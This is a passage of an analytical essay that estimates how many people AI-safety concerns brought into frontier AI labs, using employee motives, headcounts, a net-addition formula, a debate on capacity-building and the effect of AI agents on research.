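| Nicholas Joseph | Possibly safety | Robotics | Pretraining | Filled | Moderate |
| Neel Nanda | Safety | Trading at Jane Street | Interpretability | Filled | Fairly strong |
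| Holden Karnofsky | Safety | Funding safety work | Safety policy | Filled | Fairly strong |
| Shunyu Yao | Better prospects than in physics | Another AI lab | Reinforcement learning | Filled | Moderate |
| Trenton Bricken | Fit with his research | Neuroscience, or Anthropic later | Interpretability, audits | Filled | Moderate |
| Jack Lindsey | Neuroscience was too hard | Another technical AI job | Interpretability | Filled | Moderate |
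| Joshua Batson | Scientific interest | Biology or another AI job | Interpretability | Filled | Weak |
| Adam Jermyn | Safety | Independent safety research | Interpretability | Filled | Fairly strong |

Most of the fourteen moved early in their careers. At least six had a friend, relative or useful acquaintance at or close to the lab. Several had more than one motive, and those who talk about AI's importance could easily have entered the field without fearing AI.

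The four who came for safety had better alternatives outside the frontier labs than most of the others did. Only Brown worked mainly on capabilities, but he may have sped up AI more than the other three combined.

Four in fourteen is not a reliable estimate of the share of lab employees who came for safety, because the people in the table are known because they founded a company, published notable research or gave interviews. Several also recruited each other, so the table contains fewer independent cases than rows.

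### How many people work at the labs

Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which cites the company's IPO filing. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce over a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If the share was still 56% in September, Anthropic had about 3,000 technical employees.

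OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, which cites the Financial Times. If OpenAI was halfway through that growth by the autumn and had the same share of technical staff as Anthropic, it had about 3,500 technical employees. The estimate for Google DeepMind is the least certain, but assuming another 3,500 technical employees there brings the total for the three labs to about 10,000.

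Staff counts for private companies are often out of date, and the research group Epoch AI warns that a published number may describe the company as it was months earlier. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated in May 2026, puts the company's total staff at about 3,000, far fewer than the 5,300 the company reported for September. Anthropic may have hired very quickly that summer, but the chart was probably also out of date.

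AI safety is a much smaller field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as governance, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A commenter on the copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the 2025 figure is probably a significant underestimate because it omits dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work.

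Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests from a rough estimate of the companies' staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

### What 1,100 signatures can show

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* had over 1,100 signatures from lab employees at its launch. If they all came from technical staff at the three labs, about 11% of those staff signed. If they came from all kinds of employees, closer to 6% of the labs' total staff signed, assuming that technical staff also make up 56% of Google DeepMind's employees.

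This gives a rough idea of how many lab employees are worried about AI, but not of how many joined because they were worried. An engineer who joined for the salary or out of curiosity in 2023 may have signed the letter after becoming alarmed by what the models could do in 2026. Somebody else may have joined Anthropic to reduce risk but declined to sign because the letter seemed unwise or bad for their career.

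The signatures suggest that many worried employees don't work on safety. If the technical safety field grew as quickly after 2025 as it had since 2022, it had about 750 people by the summer of 2026. Even if all of them worked at labs and signed the letter, about 350 signatures would have come from other staff. Many safety researchers work at non-profits and universities, so the number of signatories who build products, run computers or train models is probably higher. It would be lower if the estimate of 750 undercounts the safety field.

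### People who leave or never come

The argument that AI is dangerous also keeps people out of AI. Some people leave frontier labs because of it, and others never apply. They reduce the frontier workforce only if they would have been part of it without the safety argument. Someone who joined because of safety concerns and later quit because of them has no net effect on the size of the workforce after leaving.

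Leaving a lab over safety can also be plain reshuffling, as it was when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and went on building frontier models.

No public count separates departures over safety from departures for money, family or a better job. SignalFire's retention figures imply that roughly a quarter of recent hires at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI left within two years. At that rate, 2,500 of 10,000 technical staff would leave. If 2% of those leaving gave up frontier work over safety and would otherwise have stayed, the loss would be 50 people. The 2% is a guess, and the estimate doesn't include people who never applied.

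Leaving Anthropic has been very expensive. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in *Mỹ*, cites a firm that tracks shareholdings, which found that about 5,100 employees each held shares worth over $1 million at Anthropic's listing price, and about 2,800 held over $10 million. The firm's chief executive told CNN that few people leave, because they know what they would give up. Low turnover is therefore weak evidence that the staff are comfortable with the company's work.

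That may change now that they can sell. IBTimes UK reports that eligible holders could transfer up to 10% of the covered shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. A worried employee who can afford to retire may be more willing to resign in 2027 than in 2025.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimate follows the accounting for newcomers at the start of this history, with the losses taken off first:

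**net addition = (N × m × o − D) × k**

Here N is the number of technical staff, m is the share of them who came because of safety, and o is the share of that group who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI. D is the number of other people who left or stayed away over safety. The term k is the number of extra workers per newcomer after pay and hiring adjust, which is e_d / (e_d + e_s) in the earlier notation. It applies to losses as well as arrivals because labs refill some of the posts that people leave.

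Every input below is an assumption. The columns for 2016–2020 describe the workforce at the end of 2020, when perhaps 500 technical people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain worked near the frontier.

| | 2016–2020, low | 2016–2020, middle | 2016–2020, high | 2026, low | 2026, middle | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff (N) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
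| Came because of safety (m) | 5% | 15% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Would have stayed out (o) | 40% | 60% | 90% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Left or stayed away (D) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Extra workers per newcomer (k) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Net addition** | **0** | **24** | **108** | **−10** | **175** | **1,280** |
| Share of technical staff | 0% | 5% | 22% | −0.1% | 2% | 13% |

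The values of o are higher for the early period because there were so few frontier jobs then. The middle value for 2026 is slightly lower than the value suggested earlier for physicists, who can't drift into AI from an ordinary software job as easily.

The values of k stay within the range Todd suggested. The middle value for the early period is higher because few people had the skills the labs wanted, and better pay would not have attracted many more quickly.

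The middle estimates suggest that safety concerns had added about seven times as many people by 2026 as by 2020, but that these people made up a much smaller share of the workforce. Early arrivals also had more room to influence the field. An engineer who joined OpenAI when tens of people were training language models could change what the lab built next, as Brown did, but one of 10,000 technical staff usually can't.

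The 2026 result depends most on the share who would otherwise have stayed out. With the other assumptions held at their middle values, raising that share from 10% to 80% raises the result from 25 to 375. Changing the share who came because of safety gives a range of 75 to 375, changing k gives 70 to 280, and changing the losses gives 150 to 200.

For 2016–2020, the result depends most on the share of staff who came because of safety. Varying that share alone across its assumed range moves the result from 6 to 51, while varying the share who would have stayed out moves it from 15 to about 38. These comparisons depend on how wide the ranges are. For someone sure that 10% of staff came for safety, that input would matter much less.

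The low case for 2026 is slightly negative. Safety concerns could have shrunk the workforce if few safety-minded people joined only because of them and a hundred others stayed away because of them. That seems unlikely, because the labs have openly recruited worried people for years, but the headcounts don't rule it out.

The net addition is also not a count of extra safety researchers. In the middle case for 2026, 1,000 technical staff came because of safety, more than the likely number of technical safety researchers worldwide. Even if half of the world's technical safety researchers worked at the three labs and all of them had come because of safety, more than 600 of the 1,000 would be doing work other than safety research. Some would be in security or other jobs that reduce risk indirectly, but many would presumably be doing capabilities work or building the tools it needs.

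### Would the money and the staff have gone elsewhere?

Founders add people by creating jobs, so their effect needs a separate estimate. Anthropic has about 3,000 technical staff, but its contribution depends on how many of the industry's technical jobs would have gone unfunded without it.

If 30% of Anthropic's technical posts were extra, X, the number of extra posts, would be 900. With equal elasticities, half of the people needed to fill them would come from outside the frontier workforce, for a net addition of 450 people. The net addition would be 150 if only 10% of the posts were extra, and 900 if 60% were. In the middle case, founding Anthropic adds more people than safety-motivated newcomers do if more than about 12% of its posts are extra.

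Investors' behaviour in 2023 suggests that X was well below the number of jobs at Anthropic. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, Anthropic grew that year from 85 employees to 300. OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770, and Cohere, another developer of language models, grew from 150 to 275. Synthesia, which makes software for creating videos, also more than doubled its staff. Investors wanted to fund AI companies in general, so much of the money that went to Anthropic would probably have gone to another one.

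In 2021, Anthropic had no product, and few people outside the field were offering to fund large language models. FTX invested, perhaps partly because of the company's mission, and without that money Anthropic might have had to stay small for longer. But early investors paid for relatively few jobs, and Anthropic did most of its hiring after it had customers.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by 2026. Its third-quarter revenue alone was $16.8 billion. An investor attracted by that revenue might not have cared about safety, and without Anthropic would have looked for whichever company was serving those customers instead. OpenAI or Google would have needed more staff to serve them.

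Competition could make X larger than this comparison suggests. Business Chief reports that OpenAI planned to hire 3,500 more people to help it keep pace with Google and Anthropic. If competition from Anthropic explains even 300 of those jobs, they belong in X, because Anthropic's founders would have caused their old employer to hire faster.

Most of Anthropic's experienced AI researchers would probably have worked at another lab otherwise. Fortune names Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby among the former Google researchers who joined it. Competing labs clearly want to keep such people. Some top researchers at OpenAI can earn over $10 million a year, and Google DeepMind reportedly enforces noncompete clauses that stop some researchers from joining rivals for 6 to 12 months.

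Because of those clauses, moves between labs can briefly shrink the working population. A researcher bound by one is still paid but does no active work. If 100 researchers each sat out nine months before changing labs, the field would lose 75 researcher-years without anybody leaving it. That is small beside a workforce of 10,000, but it could matter for a speciality that only a few hundred people understand.

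It is harder to say where the outsiders would have gone without Anthropic. Some engineers who learned machine learning there could have learned it at Google, and many more would have found AI jobs after 2023. Those most likely to have stayed out of AI wanted to work on safety with frontier models and would have refused an ordinary lab. They may be a small part of the company, but they are the part that required both the arrival of newcomers and the founding of a safety-branded lab.

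Founding labs therefore plausibly added a few hundred technical people by 2026. This is roughly equal to the middle estimate for newcomers, or somewhat higher, with the same wide uncertainty. The two estimates can be added together because the accounting for a new lab includes both the posts it creates and the people it attracts.

### Did arguments about AI risk create the labs?

The founders' worries may have produced more than Anthropic. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* cites a New York Times account in which many of the three labs' backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it. If all three labs exist because of that fear, it could have brought far more people into frontier AI than any survey of employees would show.

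This is the basis for the objection, in the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, that capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far if it led to all three labs.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds it "pretty plausible" that capacity-building has been strongly harmful on balance, but does not think this is obvious, even if the labs are counted against it. He argues that anyone who attributes harms this broadly must attribute benefits just as broadly. People who worried about AI early now have a public record of doing so for altruistic reasons, and others turn to them when deciding what to do. This might outweigh the harm done by speeding up AI.

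Asya Bergal, who wrote the essay and makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, is unpersuaded for much the same reasons. She suspects the world would be worse off without the movement that capacity-building helped create. She also doubts that people would have had much more time to prepare if the labs hadn't sped up AI. In that slower world, people would have understood the danger less.

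It is fair to reply that the benefits count too, but that doesn't show how large the benefits or the harms are. The benefits also don't have to come with the harms. A movement that published research, advised governments and warned the public might have kept most of its credibility without starting three companies. To defend founding the companies, Bergal would need to point to benefits that came from the labs, such as access to frontier models for safety research or an example that competitors copied.

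One benefit of Anthropic that neither of them mentions in these replies is money. Tiền Phong's figures imply that the staff's shares were worth at least $80 billion at the listing price, including those of the roughly 600 employees it says held over $100 million each. If the staff gave 1% of that to AI safety, they would give $800 million, more than five times what Bergal's team gave away in 2025. Taxes, falling share prices and employees changing their minds could reduce that amount, and a fund that large would attract people who only wanted the money.

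The objection also conflates arguments about risk with organised recruitment. MATS began in late 2021, after all three labs had been founded, so programmes like it can't have caused their founding. Baidu hired Amodei without help from the safety movement. But Amodei's work on safety shaped the team that later left OpenAI, and the case for founding Anthropic depended on the belief that a careful company should be at the frontier. Arguments about risk seem essential to Anthropic's founding. For DeepMind and OpenAI they were one reason among several, and ambitious researchers with rich backers might have started something similar without them.

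Habryka thinks some capacity-building undermines what other capacity-building has achieved. His best short test is whether a project mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a programme that places someone on a pretraining team has done badly, even if that person remains sincerely worried about safety. Bergal prefers to judge programmes by how many people they bring into work on catastrophic risks relative to how much they speed up AI, and expects most to look extremely good by that measure.

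Bergal's more convincing argument is that new recruits should speed up AI much less than earlier ones did. The estimates above are consistent with this, with the middle case falling from 5% of technical staff in 2020 to 2% in 2026. But her job is to fund this work, which gives her a reason to expect it to turn out well.

### What one more person adds when AI does much of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Other company figures also suggest that headcount now measures less of its research effort than it used to.

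Financial Express reports that AI agents overtook Anthropic's staff in hours worked in March 2026. By August, agents directed by employees worked about six times as many hours as the people did, and in research the ratio was 19 to one. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, especially if the agent spends it on an approach that fails, so the research ratio doesn't mean that Anthropic effectively has 20 times as many researchers.

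Output figures are also hard to interpret. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But it is easy to produce a lot of code, and engineers do not build models 45 times as good. In sales, where output is harder to inflate, the Financial Express article gives an increase of 1.7 times in deals closed per person between December 2025 and May 2026. The company was also telling investors how productive it was, which gave it a reason to publish its most impressive numbers.

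Agents could make an additional researcher either more or less important. A researcher with a good idea can now have agents test many versions of it, so the best people may accomplish far more than they could in 2020. But agents need computing power, and if a lab has already assigned all its chips, a new researcher's experiments take machine time from someone else's.

Suppose that adding 1% more people to a lab once produced 1% more research but now produces only 0.5% more, because the rest depends on agents and computing power. The 175 people in the middle estimate for 2026, or 1.75% of the workforce, would then add about 0.9% to research instead of 1.75%. If 1% more people produced only 0.2% more research, the 175 would add less than 0.4%. These percentages are illustrations, and a lab could keep the return higher by buying more chips whenever it hired more researchers.

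Anthropic's spending has already moved in this direction. In April 2026, its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs for the first time. Rai notes that those staff costs exclude pay in shares. Including it would make them much higher, and customer prices also overstate what it costs Anthropic to run Claude.

Junior employees fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires to 9%, and about a third of the machine-learning managers it surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI. This is particularly relevant to people who switch fields, since many of the people in this history entered through temporary or junior positions, where a lab could let them learn. If there are fewer such positions, another newcomer is more likely to displace a similar applicant, and k falls towards the bottom of its range. Scientists with doctorates may be less affected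 if labs hire them as experienced researchers.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, which the company justifies by claiming it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic concedes in the filing that using AI to build more advanced AI could pose a considerable safety risk. Under that plan, the few people who decide what the agents work on and how much computing power goes to safety could affect the pace of AI more than hundreds of new employees. Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 includes those few people but gives them no extra weight.
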